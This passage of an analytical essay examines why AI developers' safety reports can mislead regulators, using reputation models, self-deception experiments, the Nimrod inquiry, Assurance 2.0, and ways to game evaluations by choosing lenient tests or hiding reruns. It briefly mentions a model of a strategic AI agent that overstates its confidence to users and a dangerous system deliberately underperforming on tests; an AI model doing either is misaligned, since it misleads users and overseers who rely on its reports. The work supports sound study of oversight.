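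A reputation for honesty and a reputation for competence can reward opposite reports. If the prior is still 0.80, the regulator thinks a developer is 85% likely to be honest, and dishonest developers always report "safe", then an adverse report proves that the developer is honest. A favourable report lowers the probability of honesty from 0.85 to 0.81 if it turns out to be right, and to 0.59 if it turns out to be wrong. The table compares these results with the effect on a reputation for competence, which is again calculated on the assumption that the regulator expects honest reports from everyone.

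| Signal | Report | Expected reputation for competence | Expected reputation for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable (honest) | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Favourable | Adverse (false) | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Adverse | Adverse (honest) | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Adverse | Favourable (false) | 0.43 | 0.71 |

A developer that wants to seem competent would hide bad results and report good ones truthfully. A developer that wants only to seem honest would publish bad results, but it would also call a safe system unsafe. If all honest developers did that, adverse reports would become routine and the regulator would stop learning from them. A regulator that makes its distrust of favourable reports very plain can therefore discourage developers from reporting good results accurately.

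Employees of AI companies may also avoid saying how little delay their company would accept for the sake of safety, because an accurate account would damage its reputation for being responsible. People outside the companies may avoid the subject too, for fear of making low standards seem normal. Public discussion can then focus more on demanding methods, including safety cases, than is justified by how likely companies are to adopt them. This argument from incentives does not establish how often employees withhold such views, but it does show that concern for appearances can hide risk even when nobody is trying to win approval for a particular system.

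### A judge who chooses between advisers

The pressure to conform depends on how the audience rewards a good reputation. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must pick one of two speakers, each of whom wants only to be picked. The truth is a position between −1 and 1, with all positions equally likely. One speaker is an expert who knows it exactly, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The judge has a rough private indication of the truth but does not know which speaker is the expert.

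Suppose the judge knows from her own information that the truth lies between −0.3 and 0.7. She can dismiss a speaker who claims −0.8. If one speaker claims 0.1 and the other 0.6, both could be right, and she considers them equally credible. If she settled such ties with a coin toss, speakers would favour claims near the middle of the scale, because those are more likely to fit whatever information she has. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the judge instead picks the more extreme claim, 0.6. This removes the advantage of moderate claims, and the expert then does best by telling the truth. They prove that no other procedure would identify the expert more often, even one that the judge committed to in advance.

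Hörner and Onuchic mainly apply their model to a person comparing answers from two AI chatbots, one of which has access to the relevant facts. The closest parallel in safety reporting would be a regulator who has some information of its own and hears conflicting conclusions about the same system from a developer and an outside evaluator. The model suggests that such a regulator should not automatically side with the more expected conclusion. But both speakers in the model care only about being chosen. A developer also wants its system approved, and Hörner and Onuchic do not show that the judge's rule for choosing between speakers would keep it honest.

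### Doubts about honesty and ability together

No published model appears to deal specifically with how developers report in safety cases. The nearest recent one is in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), which models an AI agent and a user who is unsure of both its honesty and its ability. For each task, the agent privately knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other to the user. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones want to earn as many fees as possible. More able agents draw tasks that suit them more often. The user learns whether the agent would succeed at a task only by delegating it.

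Arghal and colleagues analysed two rounds of this game and proved that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either. If the user believed that they were all honest, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. An agent that expected to fail could then claim confidence without risking its reputation for honesty. The risk of exposure deters lying only while the user suspects that some agents lie, so it can reduce lying but not eliminate it.

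This qualifies the earlier result that a developer in the numerical example would tell the truth if its later approvals were worth at least 1.8 times the present one. That calculation assumed that the regulator always treats a failure as a possible lie. The Confidence Game has the same kind of threshold when one failure would end the user's trust in the agent, but an agent that values the future enough to pass that threshold still exaggerates some of the time. It exaggerates just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to trust it again. Agents with better reputations exaggerate more often, and an agent whose reputation would survive a failure always claims high confidence. Strategic agents can also understate their confidence, but only if the user believes that honest agents are in the minority.

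Several features of the game also apply to a developer reporting to a regulator. The developer gains from approval whether or not the system later proves safe, approval makes the truth more likely to come out, and the regulator may doubt both the developer's honesty and its competence. However, the proof does not fully apply. In the Confidence Game, more and less able agents know their chances of success equally well, so a failure after an honest report is not evidence about ability. When a developer honestly calls an unsafe system safe, its tests have missed something, so it loses reputation for competence even if nobody suspects a lie. Honest reporting therefore remains possible where the prior is moderate and approval is not too valuable.

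Arghal and colleagues also assume that the agent knows its true chance of success, so every false report in their model is deliberate. But a developer may be wrong about its own system, and it can then mislead a regulator while reporting what it believes.

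## Developers who believe their own favourable conclusions

The threat of exposure deters only a developer that knows its report is false. A developer that thinks its system is safe expects later events to prove it right, so concern for its reputation gives it no reason to report otherwise.

A developer can come to believe its own favourable conclusion in three ways. It may start out so confident that even a fair reading of bad results leaves it convinced. It may misread bad results, for example by blaming a failure on the test. Or it may never look for them. All three errors appear in the history of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case became a notorious example of false assurance.

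### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) later told nuclear engineers that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and no automatic extinguisher covered. The design had carried this risk for decades.

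The Nimrod's recent safety case took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was among them. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

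The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of safety, but much of that evidence came from when the aircraft was younger and flew less demanding missions. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft typically assessed them as designed and ignored their age. The Nimrod's record also included evidence of danger, since the fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to regard as normal. In a chapter of his review reproduced by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, Haddon-Cave criticises management between 1998 and 2006 for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past failures of the hot-air ducts.

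Sincere error explains only part of what went wrong. The review also found that BAE deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards it had left open, and it blamed cynicism as well as incompetence and complacency. BAE responded that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But the ministry had every reason to want the truth, and its staff still signed off the safety case during a slide presentation. They too believed that the aircraft was safe, so they were poorly placed to notice that the safety case did not support that belief.

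### Starting out too confident

In the numerical example, a system is safe with probability 0.70 before any tests. Suppose the regulator knows this but the developer starts at 0.80, perhaps because its earlier systems caused no trouble. After an adverse signal, the developer still puts the probability of safety at 0.57, while the regulator would put it at 0.44 on the same evidence. A developer that only wants to be right therefore reports "safe" where the regulator would have concluded "unsafe". The error comes only from the developer's starting probability, because it applies Bayes' rule correctly and is not trying to win approval or conform to what others expect.

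If the developer is overconfident by just over five percentage points, its starting probability will exceed 0.75 and outweigh an adverse signal. A second adverse signal, from a separate team with the same average accuracy, would correct this mistake by lowering the developer's estimate to 0.31, and the developer would then report "unsafe".

However, an overconfident developer has little reason to seek that evidence. At 0.80, it will report "safe" whatever a single round of testing finds, so it sees the test as a formality. Excessive confidence can lead people to stop looking for evidence, as when the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" turned its safety case into a box-ticking exercise.

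### Misreading bad results

Now suppose that developers start at the correct 0.70 but sincerely misread 40% of their adverse signals as favourable. Among 1,000 systems, 400 give an adverse signal, so 160 of these now receive a favourable report, and 90 of those 160 are unsafe. A favourable report then implies:

P(safe | favourable report) = (525 + 70) / (600 + 160) = 595 / 760 = 0.78

This is below the regulator's threshold of 0.80, so a favourable report no longer leads to approval. The tipping point is about 31% of adverse signals, the same as for deliberate slant.

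Developers in this example never mistake good results for bad ones, so the probability of safety after an adverse report is still 0.44. A regulator should therefore take an optimistic developer's warning as seriously as anyone else's.

Unlike deliberate slant, sincere misreading may have a limit, because some results are too clear for a developer to explain away. If that limit is low enough, the regulator can still rely on favourable reports.

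The damage also depends on whether the regulator knows about the error. In the table, approving an unsafe system still counts four times as much as refusing a safe one.

| Developers' behaviour | Does the regulator know? | Systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report their signals accurately | Yes | 600 | 75 | 175 | 475 |
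| Misread 40% of adverse signals | Yes | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Misread 40% of adverse signals | No | 760 | 165 | 105 | 765 |
| Start at 0.80 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Start at 0.80 | No | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 1,200 |

Initial overconfidence does the most harm in this example because it suppresses every adverse signal. A regulator that takes the reports at face value approves four times as many unsafe systems as it would with accurate reports.

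### How hopes become beliefs

So far the errors have had no cause. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, modelled one possible cause, the pleasure of expecting good things. In their model, a person's belief is a compromise between that pleasure and the psychological cost of departing from the evidence. They applied it to people who receive information, such as a broker's clients, but it fits a developer reading its own test results equally well. If the developer plans to release its system, the compromise works out as

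believed odds of safety = odds that the evidence supports × e^(w × s),

where s is how much better off the developer would be if the system were safe rather than unsafe, and w measures how prone it is to wishful thinking. If w × s is 0.54, the odds rise by a factor of 1.7. After an adverse signal, the developer would then believe that its system was safe with probability 0.57 instead of 0.44, exactly as if it had started at 0.80. The model implies that people deceive themselves most when they have most at stake, which is also when a regulator most needs an accurate report.

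The economist Roland Bénabou argued in *Groupthink* (2013) that colleagues can reinforce each other's wishful thinking. In his model, the members of an organisation receive the same bad news about a shared project, and each either accepts it or finds a way to ignore it. Ignoring it spares a person anxiety for the moment but leads them to carry on with a project they should abandon.

Denial spreads when colleagues who ignore bad news will make a bad outcome worse, because the truth then becomes more painful for everyone else to accept. It stays limited when their carrying on would help the others, since that makes the truth easier to bear. Harmful delusions tend to spread down a hierarchy, because a subordinate's future depends more on the leaders' decisions than a leader's future depends on the subordinates'.

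If colleagues' denial doubled what our developer's employees had at stake, an employee who saw an adverse signal would, by Augias and Barreto's formula, put the probability of safety at 0.70, the same as before the tests.

In Bénabou's model, two organisations with the same incentives can also settle into different stable outcomes, with one facing bad news and the other ignoring it. Members may want to protect dissenters before any bad news arrives but silence them once it does. The theory explains how a company of capable people could sincerely agree on a conclusion that few of them would have reached alone, but it does not establish how common such collective denial is.

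### Experiments on self-deception

There is experimental evidence that people become more confident when they expect to persuade someone. In the first of two experiments in *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) divided 288 people into groups of four and gave them an intelligence test. They then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing others, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, all participants privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, under payment rules that made an honest estimate the most profitable.

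Since two of every four people are in the top two, accurate estimates would average 50%. The control group averaged 57.8%, and the group that expected to persuade averaged 62.0%. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it stopped being significant when Schwardmann and van der Weele removed one outlier from the control group. They repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a clearer gap, with averages of 60.8% for the group that expected to persuade and 54.4% for the control group.

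Higher confidence also led interviewers to rate people more highly. Before the interviews, each person in the persuading group received a hint about their result that was right 75% of the time. Schwardmann and van der Weele compared people who had done equally well but received different hints, and estimated that each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' assessment by about 0.32 points. They did not detect this effect among interviewers who had first taken a short tutorial on spotting lies.

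A later study, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), tested experienced debaters at international competitions that assign sides of a motion at random. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue, and the random assignment means this cannot be due to people choosing the side they already believed. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of debate and under a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate beliefs. A larger reputational penalty for being wrong may therefore not cure optimism, because it is also just a stronger incentive to be accurate.

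People who expect to persuade others may also avoid unwelcome information. When Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) let participants gather information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade someone searched in ways likely to bring good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

None of these experiments involved engineers assessing a product, and participants formed their beliefs over minutes or hours rather than months. The measured effects were also modest, but a developer near the threshold would not need to deceive itself much. A shift of 6.4 points, as in the larger of the first two experiments, would raise its belief from 0.70 to 0.76, enough to outweigh an adverse signal.

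### Leveson's criticism and Assurance 2.0

If arguing for a conclusion makes people believe it, writing a safety case could itself lead developers to believe that their system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the method's best-known critic and set out her objections in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objections, beginning with confirmation bias: people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She has also suggested that regulators who read such arguments adopt their authors' point of view instead of challenging it.

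Other safety engineers have disputed how much of this is specific to safety cases. In a mailing-list message, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, came from a contributor who knew of companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and who saw no systematic bias. These are professional impressions rather than tests. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common objections to safety cases as based on false premises, but they consider confirmation bias a credible one. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that the bias may be impossible to avoid entirely.

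*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) responds to this problem by requiring people who write safety cases to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument could fail. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak for the claim. For example, a developer may claim that its model cannot carry out a cyber-attack because testers failed to make it do so, but real attackers may have better tools. Other defeaters are evidence that the claim is false. The writers must answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or record the remaining doubt and consciously accept it. They can also write a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe.

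The method also sets a stricter test for evidence. Authors must ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

(P(evidence | claim) − P(evidence | counterclaim)) / (P(evidence | claim) + P(evidence | counterclaim)).

Evidence scores zero if it is equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false. In the numerical example, a favourable signal scores (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.50. A favourable report from a developer that misreads 40% of its bad results scores (0.85 − 0.55) / (0.85 + 0.55) = 0.21. The formula does not include the developer's starting confidence, so an author who uses the formula cannot make the evidence look stronger by being sure of the conclusion beforehand.

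Someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and an optimist may estimate them badly. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of numbers. Their example is a testing tool that engineers had thoroughly checked against an earlier version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, those checks don't show whether the tool works for the new ones, however strong the evidence seems. The method can prompt an author to ask whether the requirements have changed, but it cannot guarantee that an author who is convinced of the answer will investigate.

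Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks. In a fragment with seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. Modest optimism about the components can therefore greatly inflate confidence in the conclusion. If an author rated each component at 99.3% when the evidence justified only 95%, the justified confidence in the whole would be about 70%, assuming that the components are independent. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders help search for defeaters.

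Engineers in other industries already use parts of this approach. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found that peer review, defeaters and checklists were their most common ways of checking an argument. The interviewees also described obstacles, including extra work and subjective results. Specialists disagree about whether answering a defeater should increase confidence in the claim or only restore it to its previous level. If it increases confidence, an optimistic author could make a claim seem stronger by listing many weak objections and answering them.

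### Safety cases or risk reports

Haddon-Cave described military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies and recommended calling them "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk rather than to assume safety. But he wanted to keep the method, which he called invaluable when properly used. He also recommended that the armed forces write these documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

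In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes a larger change. It argues that writing a safety case makes researchers advocates, who have to explain why a model is safe. Companies would probably go ahead even without a good argument, so researchers would face pressure to make the company look as good as possible. A risk report would instead gather the strongest evidence for and against danger, including safety incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks that the evidence cannot rule out. It would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it.

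A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that renaming safety cases "risk reports" would hardly change what researchers write, because someone unwilling to describe an extreme danger in one would probably leave it out of the other. The experiments give this objection some support. Schwardmann and van der Weele's participants became overconfident because they stood to gain from persuading someone, and someone writing a risk report may have just as much to gain. But the debaters' beliefs followed the side they were assigned to, which suggests that assigning one person to argue that the system is unsafe would do more than renaming the document. The dissenting report in OpenAI's training guidelines is an attempt at this.

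Redwood Research also considers a more serious objection about the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, a failed safety case means the company cannot show its system is safe. A risk report on the same system might conclude only that there is no compelling evidence of danger. In the numerical example, the regulator would refuse an untested system, while another that intervened only when the evidence lowered the probability of safety below 0.50 would allow it. A developer that had avoided looking for bad results would benefit from the second rule.

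Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but it expects them to produce bad safety cases rather than stop. It suggests that a risk report could include both a safety case and criticism of it, and that companies should acknowledge when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, noted that the 104-page report left out several kinds of risk. The commentary proposed that future reports include a section listing the risks they had not considered, with a reason for leaving out each one.

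## The developer chooses what to test and what to show

A developer can write any conclusion it likes in a safety case, but test results, scripts and logs are harder to forge. If the regulator relies mainly on this evidence, cheap talk is the wrong model of safety reporting. The developer then influences the regulator by choosing which tests to run and which results to show.

### Why silence should count as bad news

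The unravelling argument says that hiding bad news brings no benefit, and it goes back to two papers published in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and buyers can count them after the sale, so lying is pointless. The seller can still say nothing, or say something vague such as "at least six". Buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits what the seller says, the seller does best by stating the true number.

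Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, because that makes concealment as tempting as possible. Disclosure in his model therefore doesn't depend on reputation.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made essentially the same argument about what he called persuasion games, with a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. His proof, applied to safety reporting, starts from the fact that a developer can always show everything, so in equilibrium no developer receives a worse assessment than its full evidence deserves. The regulator's assessments must also be right on average, so if some developers received better assessments than they deserved, others would have to receive worse ones than they deserved. None do, so every developer receives the assessment that full disclosure would have given it.

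This works only for statements that someone can check. In Grossman's example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. For qualities too hard to verify, Grossman suggested a warranty against an event everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers would then distrust a seller who offered less than full cover. A developer could hardly honour a warranty against a disaster that killed 1,000 people, so warranties are a poor substitute for evidence about the largest risks.

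### When the regulator cannot tell whether evidence exists

Milgrom noted that buyers in his model can in effect verify a seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He thought it would be worth studying cases where buyers cannot check how much evidence a seller has, but he left that to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. His explanation was that investors do not know whether a manager has such information, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one,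 and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one.

Suppose that half of all developers in the numerical example get no usable result from their tests. Among 1,000 systems, 500 then have no result, and 350 of those are safe. Of the other 500, 200 have an adverse result, and about 88 of those are safe. If the developers of all 700 systems stay silent, the regulator should conclude:

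P(safe | silence) = (350 + 87.5) / (500 + 200) = 0.625

A developer that withholds an adverse result raises the regulator's estimate that its system is safe from 0.44 to 0.625. Developers that had no result get the same estimate, although their systems are safe with probability 0.70.

A regulator that approves systems only when the probability of safety is at least 0.80 would refuse all of them anyway, so a developer gains nothing by hiding the result. Hiding it helps when a system can go ahead unless the evidence lowers that probability below 0.50. Under that rule, a developer can hide an adverse result and still release the system, unless the regulator was at least 89% sure beforehand that the tests would produce a result. Developers in Britain and California work under a rule closer to the second, because nobody there has to approve a release.

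### Late, missing and reused reports

The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, has collected cases in which evidence was missing or disputed. Gallagher describes one involving Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, the company released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance.

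When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think, a spokesperson replied that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that people had therefore spent seven days using a model whose evaluations Google had not published.

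Google's second reply may well have been true. But outsiders could not examine the additional results, so Google could have called them good whether or not they were. By Grossman's reasoning, users should have assumed the worst until they saw the results. Dye's argument explains why they might not. Reports take time to write, and a company that publishes a week late may have nothing to hide. As long as innocent delays are common, users can infer little about a report's contents from its lateness.

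In February 2026, OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, the company's own framework then required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability, so evidence on whether the model had it was missing. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

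Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI's reading creates a poor incentive. If a precaution applies only after a test detects some ability, a developer can avoid the precaution by never building the test. Even a regulator that demanded every result would not learn about the ability, because there would be no result to report.

Elon Musk's company xAI was late with its framework. Gallagher reports that its February 2025 draft was largely placeholders and that a fuller version followed in August, six months after the company's own deadline. The new version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Full disclosure would not have settled the dispute over whether the result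 counted.

The Midas Project's cases show that a developer can release a model while the safety evidence for it is missing or in dispute. The project looks for broken commitments, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often companies publish complete reports on time.

### How readers use partial evidence

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious of missing evidence. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Makers of healthier food tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, for instance, but makers of less healthy food often do not.

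Their own experiment tested how people choose AI systems when they know little about them. Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions, judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to grant a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score from earlier testing. The score was only a partial guide because a third of the bad systems also scored highly.

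With six bad systems, for example, four good ones and two bad ones had high scores, so choosing a high scorer raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%. The scores did not change how often participants delegated, but participants made better choices when they did. Each correct decision was worth 30 coins. For each set of ten decisions, participants who saw the scores earned about 36 coins more than the uninformed group when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were. When nine were bad, only one in four high scorers was good, and the gain was 8 coins, which was not statistically significant.

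Over 30 rounds of feedback, participants without scores barely improved their estimates of how many systems were bad, and they trusted AI too much when most of the systems were bad. Another group of 30 people also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the one good system among the ten, but they still delegated too few of their decisions (58%).

Erlei and colleagues decided what participants saw, so no seller chose to hide anything, and a missing score was not a sign of bad quality. The results therefore don't test unravelling directly. A regulator's staff may also reason better than people recruited online. But the experiment suggests that partial evidence is most useful when bad systems are fairly rare, and that readers can remain too trusting when bad systems are common.

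### Designing a test that is easy to pass

The developer can also gain an advantage by choosing the test, even if it shows the regulator everything. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow called this problem "Bayesian persuasion" in a 2011 paper. In their model, the sender commits to a test in advance, and the receiver sees both the test's design and its result. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris describe the paper as influential.

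In the numerical example, suppose that the developer can design any test it likes. It will want every safe system to pass, since failing one only loses an approval. It will also want as many unsafe systems to pass as the regulator will tolerate. If x is the share of unsafe systems that pass, the regulator still approves as long as

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30x) ≥ 0.80,

which holds up to x = 0.583. The developer's best test therefore passes every safe system and about 58% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 875 win approval, compared with 700 under a perfect test. All of the additional 175 are unsafe.

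The regulator is right to believe that a system that passes is safe with probability 0.80, but it gains nothing from the test. Approving an unsafe system counts four times as much as refusing a safe one, so the 175 unsafe systems it approves give it a loss of 700. It would have had the same loss if it had seen no evidence and refused every system.

A developer that has only the original test, which is 75% accurate, could use the same strategy on a smaller scale. If it could commit to turning 31% of its adverse results into passes, it would win 724 approvals instead of 600. The regulator can see how lenient the test is, which it can't do under cheap talk, so it doesn't have to trust the developer to stop at 31%.

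Developers can produce such a test through ordinary choices about how to look for danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design a proxy task for each, and try to get the system to perform it. If the system succeeds, they hold it back until they have dealt with the risk, and if it fails, they infer that it is probably safe.

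That inference holds only if every dangerous system can do the proxy task. A developer that chooses a very difficult task, or makes little effort to bring out the system's abilities, will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss many dangerous systems. Its test then resembles the persuasive one. An evaluator who honestly overestimates how hard the task should be would produce the same pattern.

Leaving out tests has a similar effect. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place tests on a scale of danger and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. This estimate can be too low but never too high. In their model, the chance of discovering that a system has crossed a danger threshold is

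1 − e^(−S),

where S is the combined sensitivity of the tests that cover the range between the threshold and the system's true level. If S is 2, for example, the tests reveal the danger 86% of the time. Leaving out half of that coverage lowers the figure to 63%, and with no tests in the range the danger goes unnoticed. Bova and his co-authors attribute gaps partly to competition between developers and partly to uncertainty about how quickly capabilities will grow. A deliberate gap would reduce detection just as much.

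Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review these justifications. They say development should stop if the assumptions do not hold up. They doubt that anyone can yet justify some of these assumptions, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative, because such a system might deliberately underperform on tests or find methods no evaluator had considered.

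The persuasion example shows why the power to reject a weak test matters. A regulator that can see the test's design but not reject it still has a loss of 700. If it could commit in advance to approving only systems that have at least a 0.90 probability of being safe, the developer's best test would have to fail more unsafe systems, passing only 26% of them, and the regulator's loss would fall to 311. But this works only if better tests are possible. If the only test available is right 75% of the time, a favourable result raises the probability that a system is safe to only 0.875, so a regulator with a 0.90 standard would refuse every system.

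### Running the test again

The persuasion model assumes that the regulator knows exactly how the developer tested its system, including how many times. Now suppose that the developer privately runs three independent tests, each right 75% of the time, and shows only the best result. A safe system produces at least one favourable result with probability 1 − 0.25³ = 0.984, and an unsafe one does so with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.578. A favourable result then implies:

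P(safe | best of three is favourable) = (0.70 × 0.984) / (0.70 × 0.984 + 0.30 × 0.578) = 0.799

This is just below the approval threshold. A regulator that does not know about the other tests would still put the probability at 0.875 and approve the system.

By testing three times, the developer almost reproduces the most persuasive test, which also passes about 58% of unsafe systems. It does this without designing anything special or forging a result. It does not need to run all three tests every time, because stopping at the first favourable result and not mentioning earlier failures has the same effect.

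The table compares the regulator's losses per 1,000 systems, rounded to whole numbers.

| What the developer does | Systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a perfect test | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs three tests and shows every result | 638 | 47 | 109 | 297 |
| Runs one test and shows the result | 600 | 75 | 175 | 475 |
| Openly uses the most persuasive test | 875 | 175 | 0 | 700 |
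| Secretly runs three tests and shows the best | 863 | 173 | 11 | 705 |

Repeated testing helps the regulator if it sees all the results. It would then approve systems with at least two favourable results out of three, and its loss would be well below its loss with one test. When the developer hides the reruns, the regulator does slightly worse than if it had refused every system.

Milgrom studied a related case, in which a seller has a known number of results but the buyer can absorb only a few. In the equilibrium he found, the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer is not misled, because the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result shown. A regulator can make the same adjustment only if it knows how many tests the developer ran.

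Honest developers suffer if the regulator has to guess how many tests were run. A regulator that thinks a developer is equally likely to have run one test or three would put the probability of safety at 0.83 after a favourable result, which is still enough for approval. If it suspected every developer of running ten tests, it would put the probability at only 0.71 and refuse even a developer that had run one. Requiring developers to register each test before they run it would let the regulator count the tests, provided developers could not run others in secret.

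The calculation probably overstates what developers can achieve by simply repeating a test, because three runs of a flawed test share the same flaw and so are not fully independent. But developers can also vary the prompts, the tools they give the system, and the rules for scoring its answers. Each variation gives them another chance of a favourable result, and outsiders may not recognise it as a rerun.

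### When a warning looks like a tactic

A developer can also select evidence to make AI look more dangerous, perhaps to persuade a competitor to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses two competing companies that each have a private system for detecting risks. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

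In the model, the companies may wait for very strong evidence before they act, because they fear falling behind their rivals. Even a compelling warning can then fail to make them act together. Sharing only the most alarming evidence makes this worse, because a rival that suspects exaggeration trusts the warning less.

The numerical example shows how much selection can reduce the credibility of a warning. After an adverse result from a single test, the probability that a system is unsafe is 0.56. If the rival suspects that the company ran three tests and shared the worst result, that probability falls to 0.42. The rival would then think the system more likely to be safe than unsafe, and if its suspicion was correct, it would be right to discount the warning.

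When a warning impresses a regulator because it goes against the developer's suspected bias, a competitor may still see it as a tactic. The early-warning model implies that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

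## Is a safety conclusion a binary signal?

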